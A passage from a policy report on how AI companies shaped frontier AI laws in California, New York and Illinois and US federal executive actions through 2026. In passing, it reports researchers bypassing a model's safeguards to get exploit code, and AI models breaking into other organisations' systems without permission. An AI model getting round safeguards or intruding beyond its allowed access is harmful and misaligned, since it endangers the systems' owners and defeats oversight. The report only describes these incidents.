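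Some of the other changes had several sources. More than 130 start-up founders had signed a letter warning that developers could go to jail under the bill, a fear that arose from the perjury clause. In July Wiener told an audience at Y Combinator, the investor that circulated the letter, that he was open to dropping the Frontier Model Division. Calvin attributes the removal of the pricing rule to complaints from start-ups and larger companies.

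The amendments partly addressed Meta's concern about open-source models. They exempted anyone who spent less than $10 million on fine-tuning (further training) an existing model, and limited a developer's responsibility to harm that its model had caused or "materially enabled". Anthropic had suggested a threshold of $10 million or 10% of the original model's cost, whichever was higher. But in a letter of 23 August, a coalition including the trade association CCIA (2024) said that developers of open-source models still faced "untenable" liability, though it accepted that the new text dealt with perjury and the timing of tests. Russell Wald of Stanford University thought the amendments would "appease a couple of leading AI companies" and do little for academics or open-source developers.

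The amendments would also have required developers to publish their safety plans and audit reports, with redactions, instead of only sending them to the state. They made the rules for auditors binding and allowed fines for auditors who knowingly made false reports.

OpenAI's letter to Wiener cannot have prompted any of these changes, because the company sent it on 21 August, six days after the amendments (OpenAI, 2024). In it, Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, opposed the bill because he thought Congress and federal agencies should regulate frontier models. He did not ask for any specific change. Silicon Republic's *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation* (2024) reported Wiener's reply that OpenAI "doesn't criticise a single provision of the bill". However, the letter mentions several months of contact between OpenAI and Wiener's staff, in which the company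 may have been more specific.

On the same day, Anthropic (2024) wrote to Newsom that the bill was now "halfway between our suggested version and the original bill" and that its benefits "likely outweigh its costs", though the company was not certain of this. It still disliked the attorney general's power to seek court orders before any harm, and the binding rules for auditors. The Assembly passed the bill 49 to 15 and the Senate gave it final approval 29 to 9, according to two releases from Wiener's office, *Senator Wiener’s Landmark AI Bill Passes Assembly* and *Senator Wiener’s Landmark AI Bill Heads to the Governor*.

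### The veto

In his veto message, Newsom (2024) objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, although smaller ones might prove just as dangerous. He also said it ignored whether a system was used in a high-risk setting and would apply strict standards to "even the most basic functions" of a large model. He wrote that regulation had to be based on evidence about how AI systems and their capabilities were developing.

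Newsom's point about high-risk settings is close to what Meta and Google had argued, and his demand for evidence is similar to Meta's complaint about missing standards. None of the companies' letters made his point about smaller models, and Anthropic had considered it a strength of the bill that smaller developers were largely exempt. Newsom also rejected OpenAI's main argument, writing that a "California-only approach may well be warranted" if Congress did not act.

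Other factors also influenced Newsom. At a symposium in May, before Meta and Anthropic wrote their letters, he warned that overregulation could put California "in a perilous position". In August, eight Democratic members of Congress from California urged him to veto the bill. His veto message begins by noting that California is home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies, the kind of consideration that theories of structural power emphasise.

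Newsom's stated reasons for vetoing SB 1047 also fit poorly with his decision to sign SB 53 a year later. SB 53 covers only the largest models, applies regardless of the setting in which people use them, and exempts more companies than SB 1047 would have. Unless he changed his mind, his objections to SB 1047's coverage therefore cannot have been decisive. SB 53 also imposed lighter duties, faced less opposition and followed an expert report that he had commissioned.

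### SB 53

Three academics led the group that wrote the report: Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, who had publicly opposed SB 1047; Jennifer Chayes of Berkeley; and Cuéllar, who later joined Anthropic. They published it in June 2025 and recommended transparency, incident reporting and independent evaluation. Wiener's new bill had already passed the Senate 37 to 0, but it then dealt with whistleblowers and a public computing cluster. He added the safety disclosure duties in July.

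The Assembly's privacy committee then made the bill stricter. Its July amendments included yearly independent audits, starting in 2030 to give the auditing industry time to grow (California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, 2025). The committee approved the amendments despite objections from technology companies, according to Bloomberg Law's *California Lawmakers Beef Up AI Safety Bill Over Tech Opposition* (2025).

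The audits lasted less than two months. On 5 September Wiener amended the bill again, and the committee's next analysis explains that he had narrowed it "to address opposition concerns". Among the changes were these:

- no independent audits
- full duties only for companies with revenue above $500 million, up from $100 million
- a maximum penalty of $1 million, down from $10 million
- no power for the attorney general to change which companies the law covers
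- confidential summaries, instead of published assessments, of the risks from models that a company uses internally
- no whistleblower protection for contractors
- incident reports, for some kinds of incident, only when someone has actually been harmed

One change went the other way. The July text defined a catastrophe as more than 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, and the September text lowered the casualty threshold to 50.

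The committee's explanation is good evidence that opponents got these cuts, though the committee did not say who asked for which cut. The opponents were mostly associations. The Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress opposed the bill outright, while the California Chamber of Commerce, CCIA and TechNet opposed it unless it was amended. Anthropic endorsed it on 8 September, three days after the cuts. Meta, which had fought SB 1047, gave SB 53 qualified support and called it a "step in that direction", according to AllMind, a news aggregator.

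In 2025, SB 53 met some of the requests that Anthropic had failed to get into SB 1047. It has the 15-day deadline and omits the customer checks by cloud companies, both changes that Wiener had refused Anthropic in 2024. It also exempts lawful activity of the federal government, and Anthropic had asked in 2024 for an exception for military and intelligence operations. But SB 53 has no liability rule, and Anthropic had described liability after a catastrophe as the core of its proposal.

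OpenAI still wanted national rules, and argued in a letter to Newsom about "harmonized" regulation that consistent federal guidelines were the best way to encourage innovation and stay ahead of China. SB 53 allows California's emergency services office to accept a federal law or guidance document in place of the state's own incident reporting rules if it is at least as strict. If OpenAI "successfully influenced" the law, as Curi wrote, this clause is a likely example, although legislators have their own reasons to avoid duplicating federal rules.

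### New York's late alignment

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, when California's bill did not yet require safety disclosure. Assembly member Alex Bores co-wrote the act, and an industry-funded group later spent millions to defeat him. The version sent to Governor Hochul would have barred companies from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and it set penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones.

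Hochul negotiated with the bill's sponsors until December and signed it only after they agreed to amendments that brought it close to SB 53. The amendments set a threshold of $500 million in revenue, cut penalties to a tenth of their original size and removed the ban on releasing risky models. New York kept its 72-hour deadline and set up an office to oversee the companies.

New York had also passed an audit requirement, but negotiators "quietly stripped" it after months of heavy industry influence, according to the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026). The Springfield Business Journal, however, reported that New York still requires one audit, when a developer first becomes large enough to qualify. Latham & Watkins found no equivalent of Illinois's audits in New York's law, which supports the center's account.

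The changes all favoured companies, but California's law could also explain them. By December that law was finished and the largest labs could accept it, and matching it spared Hochul the criticism that every state was writing different rules. Trump had also signed an order against state AI laws that month. A researcher would need the companies' letters to Hochul's office, and the drafts her office exchanged with the sponsors, to find out how much the companies' arguments influenced the changes.

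### Illinois and the return of the audit

Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) explains that Illinois legislators borrowed most of SB 315 from California and New York. They then added the audits that both states had dropped. From 2028, each large developer must hire an independent auditor every year to check whether it is complying. Auditors will mainly check a company against its own published framework, so a company that commits to less in its framework will have less to prove.

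At a committee hearing on 20 May, TechNet's representative, Ninia Linero, objected that the state would be requiring private auditors to make "highly subjective determinations" without national standards to guide them. Anthropic had raised a similar concern about SB 1047, warning that vague language could distract auditors from the most important safety questions.

This time Anthropic and OpenAI both supported the bill, SB 315. StateScoop quoted Anthropic praising the law for combining transparency with "independent verification". The House passed the bill unanimously, and only five senators, all Republicans, voted against it. Particle News reported that, before the bill passed, legislators removed people's right to sue under it and delayed its full effect until 2028.

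OpenAI's support was a change of position. In 2024 Kwon had argued that states should leave frontier models to the federal government and limit themselves to subjects such as hiring bias and deepfakes. By 2026 Congress had still not passed a frontier AI law, and OpenAI's Chris Lehane was arguing that similar laws in large states could serve as a national standard. The law firm Crowell & Moring considers the three laws already "essentially a national framework" in *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* (2026).

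### Do the laws only require what companies already did?

The main duty in these laws, publishing a safety plan, originated with companies. Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in 2023. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish similar documents, and by July OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the start-up Magic had them. Anthropic told Wicks that most frontier developers already had such a plan. Wiener defended SB 1047 by saying that it "asks large AI labs to do what they've already committed to doing", according to TechYes' *OpenAI exec says California’s AI safety bill might slow progress*.

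SB 53 stays even closer to existing practice. Companies choose what goes into their frameworks, and a developer can meet the duty to report on each new model by including the required information in its system card, which most labs already published. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said that companies "will be defining their own safety protocols". A think-tank executive had described this pattern to Wei and colleagues in early 2024.

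A legal duty still differs from a promise, as Anthropic explained in its letter to Newsom. Some companies had no safety plan, others had been vague about theirs, and nothing prevented any of them from misleading the public about what they did. Under SB 53, a large developer must follow its framework and must not make materially false statements about it. It can weaken the framework, but it must publish the new version within 30 days and justify the change. Wiener told legislators that "we don't know who will run these companies in a year or five years".

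Besides publishing a plan, large developers must send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from models they use only internally, normally every three months. They must also let staff raise concerns anonymously and give those who do so monthly updates on the investigation. Both large and smaller frontier developers must report incidents.

Small penalties weaken these laws. The maximum penalty under SB 53 equals about eight minutes of Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026. SB 1047 would have capped the penalty for a first violation at a tenth of the model's training cost, which had to exceed $100 million, so the cap would have been at least $10 million. A company might still fear bad publicity, or that a proven violation would be used against it in a lawsuit.

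This does not mean the companies captured the laws, because legislators often turn good industry practice into a legal minimum, which can serve the public if the practice is sound. Anthropic wanted its own approach to spread "across the industry", which would burden large rivals that had done less, but it would have wanted this whether its motive was safety or competition.

### Did divisions between companies help legislators?

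Audit requirements are the best evidence for this idea. Legislators in California and New York adopted them, then dropped them during negotiations. In Illinois, where two leading labs supported the bill, the requirements survived the trade associations' opposition. A legislator who hears from TechNet that audits are unworkable can answer that OpenAI and Anthropic are prepared to undergo them.

The states also differ in ways other than the companies' positions. Illinois acted last, when large developers were already subject to similar frameworks elsewhere and had grown much richer, and its audits do not start until 2028. The votes were so lopsided that the labs' support probably did not decide the outcome, unless that support produced the large margins. Interviews with the sponsors could help if they were willing to say whether they would have dropped the audits had OpenAI objected.

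AI companies were divided over California's SB 1047. Anthropic's cautious approval may have helped it through the legislature, but Governor Newsom sided with the opponents and vetoed it. The Senate unanimously approved the first version of SB 53 months before Anthropic endorsed the bill, so the endorsement could have mattered more to the governor than to legislators.

The labs have accepted at least one duty that they once resisted. In 2024 Anthropic wrote that a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents was more likely to distract the people responding to an incident than to help them. Illinois adopted a 72-hour deadline, and Anthropic still supported the bill. The concession is small, and the burden it creates depends on how often reportable incidents happen.

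By contrast, the companies were divided on liability, and all three enacted laws leave it to ordinary negligence law. Anthropic argued in 2024 that a developer should share responsibility if defects in its safety plan contributed to a catastrophe, while the trade associations treated liability as their main objection. According to the blog AnIntent, OpenAI had also supported a separate Illinois bill that would have protected labs from liability for catastrophic harm, which suggests that the company minded audits much less than lawsuits. The companies' opposition may not be why the liability provision was dropped, since Newsom did not mention liability in his veto message. The expert group he appointed had concentrated on transparency, and Wiener based his second bill on its report.

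## AI companies, Congress and the White House

Congress passed no frontier AI law while California, New York and Illinois were passing theirs. Federal officials instead dealt with the companies through promises, executive orders and private requests, and by the summer of 2026 they were deciding when some new models could go on sale. Conner (2026) calls this a "de facto" licensing system in *The Many Open Questions*, an article for the legal website Lawfare. Altman had asked Congress for a licensing agency in 2023, but this arrangement has no new agency, and the administration has not published the system's rules.

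### The commitments of 2023

On 21 July 2023 Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made voluntary commitments to Joe Biden's White House. They promised to have outside experts test their models before release, protect the models from theft, develop ways to mark AI-generated content, and report publicly on what their models could and could not do. In September eight more companies, including Nvidia, IBM, Adobe and Palantir, made similar promises in the second such agreement the administration negotiated, according to The Verge's *More companies commit to the White House AI safety accord*.

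The companies meant the commitments to last until regulations on the same subjects came into force, and one did within months. Biden's executive order of October 2023 required developers of the largest models to tell the government about their training and the results of their safety tests. Trump revoked the order on the first day of his second term, leaving only the companies' commitments in place.

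It is hard to say who influenced whom in 2023. OpenAI had already had outside experts test GPT-4, so officials may partly have been writing down what the industry already did. But Biden then issued an executive order that made some reporting compulsory, which went further than the companies' promises. If any of them had hoped that the commitments would take the place of binding rules, that did not happen until Trump won the 2024 election and revoked the order, 15 months after Biden issued it.

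### The campaign for preemption

OpenAI and Google asked the White House in March 2025 to support a federal law overriding state rules on frontier models. In May the House of Representatives went further and put a ten-year ban on enforcing almost all state AI laws into Trump's budget bill, with no federal rules to replace them. Senate procedure keeps most non-budget matters out of such bills, so Senator Ted Cruz of Texas turned the ban into a condition on federal money for broadband and AI infrastructure.

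The ban divided the companies. Amodei argued against it in the New York Times and proposed a federal transparency standard. State attorneys general from both parties and many Republican governors also opposed it. Marsha Blackburn, a Republican senator from Tennessee, which protects musicians against AI copies of their voices, negotiated a shorter ban with Cruz, then abandoned it and moved to delete the ban entirely. On 1 July 2025 the Senate agreed by 99 votes to 1, although the ban had passed the House and had supporters in the White House. The margin exaggerates the opposition, since Cruz and other supporters joined the majority once the ban was bound to lose.

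Supporters tried again that autumn with the annual defence bill and failed. Trump then acted without Congress, issuing an order on 11 December 2025 that set up a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court. The order told agencies to consider withholding some federal funds from states whose rules the administration judged too burdensome. It also told the Federal Trade Commission, which polices unfair business practices, to explain when a state rule requiring developers to alter a model's "truthful outputs" might amount to deception.

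The executive order cannot override state laws. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025) pointed out that the commission's policy would have no preemptive effect, though it might lead to investigations. Whether the government can lawfully withhold a particular grant depends on the statute that authorizes it. The order did little to deter states. Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act later that month, and Illinois passed a stricter law the following summer.

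The order has had more effect in court. The Justice Department joined a lawsuit that xAI had brought against Colorado's law on algorithmic discrimination, according to the law firm Pillsbury. Trump had already announced a policy of challenging such laws, so the department's decision to join is better evidence of shared aims than of xAI's influence.

### The June 2026 order

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model unusually good at finding and exploiting security flaws in software. Conner's Center for American Progress article *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* traces the executive order of 2 June to that announcement.

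Anthropic took part in the discussions that led to the order. The company wrote in *Redeploying Fable 5*, published on 30 June 2026, that it had worked closely with the government over the previous ten weeks as officials developed the order's approach. That would mean the work began in late April, about six weeks before Trump signed the order. Anthropic's contacts included the White House's cyber and science offices, the Treasury, the Commerce Department and national security agencies.

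Trump was supposed to sign an earlier draft of the AI executive order on 21 May but called it off that day. *Trump Administration Issues Revised AI Executive Order After Abandoned Signing* (binarybreakaway, 2026) quotes him saying of American AI that he would not do anything to "get in the way of that lead". According to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), by the lobbying firm BGR, the May draft gave the government up to 90 days with a model before the developer released it to other trusted partners. The signed order allows up to 30 days, closer to the 14 that some industry officials had pushed for.

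This is a rare federal case in which outsiders know the request, the earlier text and the later one, and Anthropic has confirmed that at least one lab was in touch with the drafters. The evidence that the request caused the change is weaker. BGR does not name the industry officials, and Trump's remark suggests that he needed little persuading. *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order*, published by the Washington think tank CSIS, treats the order as a victory for the "accelerationists", the people in the administration who want faster AI development. They could have shortened the period without hearing from any company.

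The official text of *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026) leaves the most important decision, which models are "covered frontier models", to the director of the National Security Agency, who uses a classified test of their ability to carry out cyber operations. A developer can ask whether its model is covered, give the government early access, and help choose the trusted partners that will get the model next. The same section rules out any reading that would authorise "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement".

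The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) described to members of Congress the gaps in this kind of voluntary scheme. A major developer might decline to take part, the definition might cover too few models, or 30 days might be too short to find the risks. A company that joins gets closer security cooperation but may face awkward questions about its training data and test results.

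Officials had until 1 August to write the detailed framework. They reportedly finished it early that month but did not publish it. In ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), a group of advocates asked Trump on 9 September to release it. Protect Democracy, a legal advocacy group, has sued for information about it (Allen, 2026, *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*). In October Conner listed questions that outsiders could not answer, including which models the framework covers and whether it stops companies from sharing models with foreign governments. The Information reported in early November that the administration was still refusing to release it.

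Keeping some of the framework secret has a security benefit, because a published test of hacking ability would help people train models to hack. Tech Policy Press' *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* suggests keeping the tests classified but publishing a threshold of computing power or capability, so that developers know when a review applies to them. The secrecy also prevents outsiders from checking whether the labs got what they wanted. Anthropic helped with the approach behind the order, but outsiders cannot compare its proposals with the rules.

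### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 9 June, Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which share the same underlying model. Fable has strong safeguards for general use, while Mythos has fewer and went only to selected partners for defensive security work. At 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, the company received a government directive barring foreign nationals from using either model, including those inside the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it cut off access for everyone.

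The government acted after learning of a report by Amazon researchers, who had bypassed Fable's safeguards. They got the model to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic objected the same day, in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), that other public models could find the same flaws. It wrote that applying this standard to everyone would "essentially halt all new model deployments" by frontier labs. It later reported that every model it tested, including some much weaker ones, could write the same attack code.

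Most of this account comes from Anthropic, which had reason to play down the flaw. The company says the government's letter gave no details of its concern. Officials have explained themselves only in general terms. Bove (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* that they feared hostile actors could get past the safeguards. Bove also cites a Politico report that Amodei had resisted requests to withdraw Fable voluntarily. If that is right, the government asked first and used its legal powers when the company refused.

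The two sides then negotiated. On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos to more than 100 American companies and federal agencies. It lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable was back on sale the next day. Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked the Amazon technique in over 99% of cases, at the cost of refusing more harmless requests. It also promised to:

- give government testers earlier access to its most powerful models and their safeguards
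- report serious ways round those safeguards quickly
- set aside staff and computing power for joint research
- work towards a shared voluntary standard for frontier labs

Anthropic acknowledged that some of these commitments reflected work it was already doing, so the concessions were smaller than they appear. But the episode is strong evidence that access does not give a lab control over officials. The directive came even though Anthropic had spent weeks helping with the June order and the government had helped test Fable's safeguards before its launch. Bove adds that Anthropic was preparing to go public, which made a quarrel with the government more expensive. The dispute looks like the bargaining between states and firms that Stopford and Strange described, with the government in the stronger position.

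In an analysis of the June order, Just Security argued that the administration could not lawfully have created a permit system for AI models without citing an existing statute or getting a new one from Congress. Ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department used export control powers that Congress had granted years before. For 18 days, the use of those powers in effect determined which AI products Americans could buy, although they were not written for that purpose.

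### GPT-5.6 and the argument about licensing

Before launching GPT-5.6, OpenAI showed the government its plans and the model's capabilities. On 26 June, at the government's request, it released the model only to a small group of partners. Altman called this "bad news" in a post and said the company had planned open access. OpenAI complied but did not want this kind of process to become "the long-term default", according to RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026). On 8 July, Axios reported that the administration had approved a broad launch.

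Accounts differ on how much control the government had over the first group of users. OpenAI wrote only that it had told the government about the partners' participation, but PYMNTS's *White House Signals Hands-On Approach to Oversight of AI Systems* describes organisations "approved" by the White House. OpenAI had planned a general release and delayed it for 12 days because officials asked.

Conner argues that the steps together amount to a licensing system, though no single step created one. After the government took Anthropic's models off the market, no other lab could treat a request as optional. The timing supports this argument, since OpenAI agreed to limit its launch while most of Anthropic's customers still had no access to Fable. But OpenAI did not cite the ban as its reason, and it already had a working relationship with the officials involved.

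A licence normally requires an authority that can refuse, applicants who have to ask, and known conditions for getting one. The June events fit the first two criteria fairly well, at least for these two companies, but not the third. Saif Khan, who advised the Biden administration on technology, called the process "opaque, almost vibes-based" in remarks to Politico that PYMNTS quotes. Axios' *AI+ Government* described a "shadow AI policy" of interventions in individual companies without clear rules.

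Conner mainly worries about abuse. Since the government helps choose who gets early access, he points out, a president could secretly give one party's national committee a new model before an election and deny it to the other's. The example is hypothetical, but he also cites the administration's fight with Anthropic over military contracts as a reason for distrust. RANE, which analyses political risk for businesses, worries instead that limits on releases will slow American companies and help their Chinese rivals. Conner accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same. He wants Congress to allow temporary restrictions on a model, subject to disclosure and court review.

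Anthropic's position is close to his. In its June statement, the company supported giving the government power to block unsafe releases through a statutory process that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". It repeated the request after the ban ended and asked for rules that apply equally to all frontier developers. Such rules would also bind its rivals, but Anthropic was asking for limits on a power the government had just used against it alone.

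### Nvidia and the chip controls

Among government decisions that followed meetings with AI companies, those on Nvidia's chip exports came soonest afterwards. In April 2025 the government began to require licences for the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed for China, which in effect stopped sales. Huang met Trump at the White House on 10 July, and four days later Nvidia announced that the government had promised to grant the licences. They met again on 3 December, and on 8 December Trump said that Nvidia could sell the more powerful H200 to China. In return, the government wanted a share of the revenue, 15% for the H20 and 25% for the H200. The timing is good evidence that Huang's access mattered, but weaker evidence of what it changed. Washington was also bargaining with Beijing over rare earth metals, and some of Trump's own advisers thought that selling chips to China would keep Chinese developers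 dependent on American technology. Companies also ask for meetings when they know that a decision is near. Huang had attended a dinner at Trump's Florida club in early April, days before the government imposed the licence requirement, so a meeting did not always help.

### The White House Accord on Super Intelligence

On 29 September 2026, Trump and six technology executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement on AI safety. The same day, Trump ordered federal agencies to use "Super Intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence". The executives were Pichai for Google, Amodei for Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Musk for xAI and Huang for Nvidia, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026). Microsoft and Amazon, which had both joined the 2023 commitments, were not on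 the list.

The agreement takes up a single page, with another for the signatures. Companies that train and deploy frontier models should have four layers of controls and audits:

1. Internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment (whether it behaves as its developers intend) during training and after release. They cover cyber, biological and chemical risks, and should ensure that models do not hack into systems.
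2. An internal team that checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems it finds.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator that assesses whether the controls work.
4. An independent committee of the company's board that receives reports from the people running the controls and from both sets of auditors, and makes sure that the company fixes the problems.

Large listed companies check their accounts in much the same way, with internal controls, an internal audit team, an outside auditor and a board committee. But financial auditors follow detailed standards, and investors can read their opinions. AI auditors have no agreed standards yet, as TechNet complained in Illinois, and under the accord their reports go to the board. None of the four layers gives officials, customers or the public a right to see those reports.

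The accord creates no new regulatory requirements. Trump called it "morally binding" and told reporters that AI companies should police themselves. A signatory that never hired an auditor would break its promise to the president without breaking any law. Breaking that promise may still have consequences, because Trump's administration had shown in June that it could take a company's product off the market. But an unwritten threat is a poor way to enforce an audit, because the president can use it against a company that has kept its promises and spare one that has not.

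In their reports on the signing, Mascellino, Axios and Reuters do not identify who drafted the text, and without an earlier draft nobody can tell what the companies added or removed. Some of the ideas predate the accord. Hassabis, Altman and Amodei had all called that summer for independent testing of the most powerful models, and the Illinois law already required outside audits from 2028. The passage on hacking came more directly from recent incidents. Anthropic had reported four cases in which its models got into other organisations' systems without permission, and OpenAI and Meta had disclosed incidents during testing. The accord leaves out the stronger parts of the three executives' plans, such as a US-led body to set standards and Amodei's proposed agency with the power to block a release.

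According to the text, it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into "laws or regulations", but the companies commit to them either way. The 2023 promises were slightly different because they were supposed to end when regulation arrived.

The signatories and the White House read that passage differently. Amodei told reporters that the accord was only "a start", which fits his earlier calls for a federal law. David Sacks, an investor who advises Trump on AI, wrote on X that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety thanks to Trump's leadership. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, took this to mean that Sacks considered the work finished. In Basu's view, the accord makes self-regulation Washington's official answer to a series of alarming safety failures.

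Sceptics can also point to money and public opinion. The Straits Times' *Trump releases AI accord with tech executives on safety controls* (2026), a Reuters report, notes that Brockman and his wife gave $25 million in 2025 to MAGA Inc., a committee that supports Trump. It also cites a poll conducted from 17 to 20 September in which 73% of respondents worried that AI companies had not done enough to prevent serious harm. With the midterms five weeks away, both the president and the companies had something to gain from a public ceremony.

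The most suspicious reading is that the companies accepted nominal supervision to satisfy public opinion and put off anything stronger, as Olney advised the railways to do in 1892. Amodei's reading is that a voluntary audit gives companies and auditors practice before a law requires one. The companies' later conduct should help show which reading is more accurate. If Congress considers a bill that makes the four layers compulsory, a company that was sincere in September has little reason to oppose it, except over details. Anthropic and OpenAI have already supported mandatory audits in Illinois.

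On the day of the signing, Trump also said that he was considering a ten-person board to police AI safety and would soon name a new official to lead White House AI policy. The companies agreed to meet regularly to set standards and best practices. Outsiders rely on the companies to announce any standard they agree on or any auditor they hire. As of early December, no federal law required the four layers.

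### Congress after the midterms

Members of Congress had begun drafting their own legislation well before the accord. The Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, a bipartisan discussion draft published in the House around the time of the June order, would override certain state AI laws for three years. In exchange, it would impose federal transparency rules, independent audits and security testing on frontier developers. A Senate draft would go further by putting a duty of care on developers, a legal obligation to take reasonable steps to prevent harm, and by letting the government block models.

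The House draft includes the preemption that OpenAI and Google had asked for, but it would put more requirements on companies than the 2025 ban, which would have overridden state laws without replacing them. The preemption would also expire after three years unless Congress renewed it. The Senate draft is closer to Anthropic's requests. The company called for a power to block unsafe releases in June 2026, and in 2024 it had asked for some liability after a catastrophe. None of the three state laws added such liability.

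Other bills cover parts of the subject. One would require certain AI models to be evaluated before deployment, and another would require the Commerce Department to tell congressional leaders about serious AI incidents. In an August article, Conner describes two more, the Frontier Act and the AI Kill Switch Act, as early attempts to deal with the issues raised by the export controls. Several senators have also written to the administration asking for details of its secret framework.

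None of these proposals had become law by early December 2026. Any bill that has not passed by 3 January 2027 lapses with the current Congress, and its sponsors would have to reintroduce it. Democrats will then control both chambers. Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, expects different state laws to remain in force but sees a chance of a federal standard and tougher oversight. Companies that want preemption will need the support of Democratic committee chairs, who can ask for more than audits in return, and then of Trump, who opposes new AI safety rules and can veto bills until January 2029.

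## Company agreements with other governments and the rules that followed

Most governments have no frontier lab, so they deal with American labs largely through agreements. Since 2025 OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed memoranda of understanding with ministries abroad. In Britain and Australia, the ministry that signed was also responsible for planned AI rules.

### What the companies offer

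OpenAI has the broadest programme. It launched OpenAI for Countries on 7 May 2025, offering governments help to build data centres on their own territory, a version of ChatGPT adapted to their citizens, and a jointly financed start-up fund (OpenAI, 2025). In return, partner countries would invest in Stargate, the company's data centre project in the United States. OpenAI wanted ten projects in the first phase.

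By January 2026 eleven countries had signed up to OpenAI's programme, each on different terms, according to RTÉ's *OpenAI seeks to increase global AI use in everyday life*. Estonia was putting ChatGPT Edu into its secondary schools. In Norway and the United Arab Emirates, OpenAI was working with other companies to build data centres and would be their first customer. In South Korea it was discussing a flood and drought warning system with the government's water authority. George Osborne, a former British finance minister, had run the programme since December, and he and Chris Lehane were pitching it to officials at Davos.

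The Emirati deal is the closest to the original offer. OpenAI's *Introducing Stargate UAE* describes a one-gigawatt cluster of AI chips in Abu Dhabi, with the first 200 megawatts due in 2026, and Emirati investment in Stargate's American sites. Many other governments get something much cheaper. OpenAI (2026) announced a separate education programme in January, and the announcement showed the flags of Estonia, the Emirates, Greece, Jordan, Slovakia, Kazakhstan, Trinidad and Tobago, and Italy. Singapore joined in May.

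A minister who signs with OpenAI is also dealing indirectly with Washington. OpenAI wrote in a paper on security that it consults US officials, including those who oversee export controls, about its partnerships abroad. One of the programme's three principles is to keep the world's most advanced AI infrastructure in America. This resembles the triangular diplomacy that Stopford and Strange described. It also makes the companies' influence harder to judge, because a country that softens its AI rules after such a deal may be trying to please the US government more than the company.

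Anthropic and Google offer less construction and more research. Anthropic opens offices, shares data on how people use its models and works with government testers. When it signed an agreement with Australia, it also announced A$3 million in partnerships with research institutions there. Google DeepMind has offered Britain engineers for public sector projects, a version of its Gemini model based on England's national curriculum, and early access to its scientific tools.

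Chinese companies compete for the same governments, which can therefore ask for more from each side. Axios' *OpenAI flags China's global ambitions* reported in June 2025 that Zhipu AI, which the Chinese government backs, was courting governments in Asia and Africa as an alternative to OpenAI for Countries. OpenAI's analysts thought Zhipu wanted to lock Chinese systems and standards into these markets before American or European companies could. This account comes from a competitor with an interest in alarming Washington, but Zhipu's chairman had said publicly that the company hoped to "contribute China's AI power to the world".

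### Four memoranda

Britain's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) has published its agreements with three labs. *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and Anthropic on AI opportunities* (DSIT, 2025) dates from February, and *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and OpenAI on AI opportunities* (DSIT, 2025) from July. *Memorandum of Understanding between the UK and Google DeepMind on AI opportunities and security* (DSIT, 2025), the longest of the three, followed in December. The Australian Government (2026) signed an agreement with Anthropic on 1 April 2026.

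| Agreement | Regulation | Safety testing | Procurement | Information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Britain and Anthropic | Nothing on legislation | Research on model risks continues with the AI Security Institute | No effect on future purchases | Anthropic's data on how people use its models |
| Britain and OpenAI | Public sector use in line with British safety standards and guidelines | Possible expansion of work with the institute | No effect on future purchases | Possible programme for sharing technical information |
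| Britain and Google DeepMind | Nothing on legislation | "Priority technical access" to frontier models for the institute | Neither advantage nor disadvantage in any competition | No sharing of personal data without a separate agreement |
| Australia and Anthropic | Anthropic will follow government expectations for data centres; no special treatment in regulatory decisions | Technical exchanges with Australia's AI Safety Institute | No special treatment in purchases or grants | Findings from Anthropic's data on AI and the economy |

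All four agreements are statements of intent without legal force. None contains a promise of lighter rules, a request for delay or any reference to a planned bill. If a government and a company did trade rules for investment, the bargain is not recorded in these texts. The Australian memorandum rules out preferential treatment in regulatory decisions, but that clause is not binding and could not prevent a minister from favouring the company out of gratitude.

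The wording on testing is mostly non-committal. OpenAI's work with the AI Security Institute (AISI), the British government body that tests advanced models, "may include" an information programme and joint research. Google DeepMind's promise of priority access is firmer, and its agreement runs for 36 months. *Deepening our partnership with the UK AI Security Institute* (Isaac and Larter, 2025) announced a separate memorandum between Google DeepMind and AISI on safety research. Anthropic's Australian terms resemble its arrangements with institutes in the United States, Britain and Japan, according to GovTech Review's *Federal government and Anthropic sign MOU for AI safety research* (2026). None of the four memoranda lets government testers stop a release or obliges a company to report an incident.

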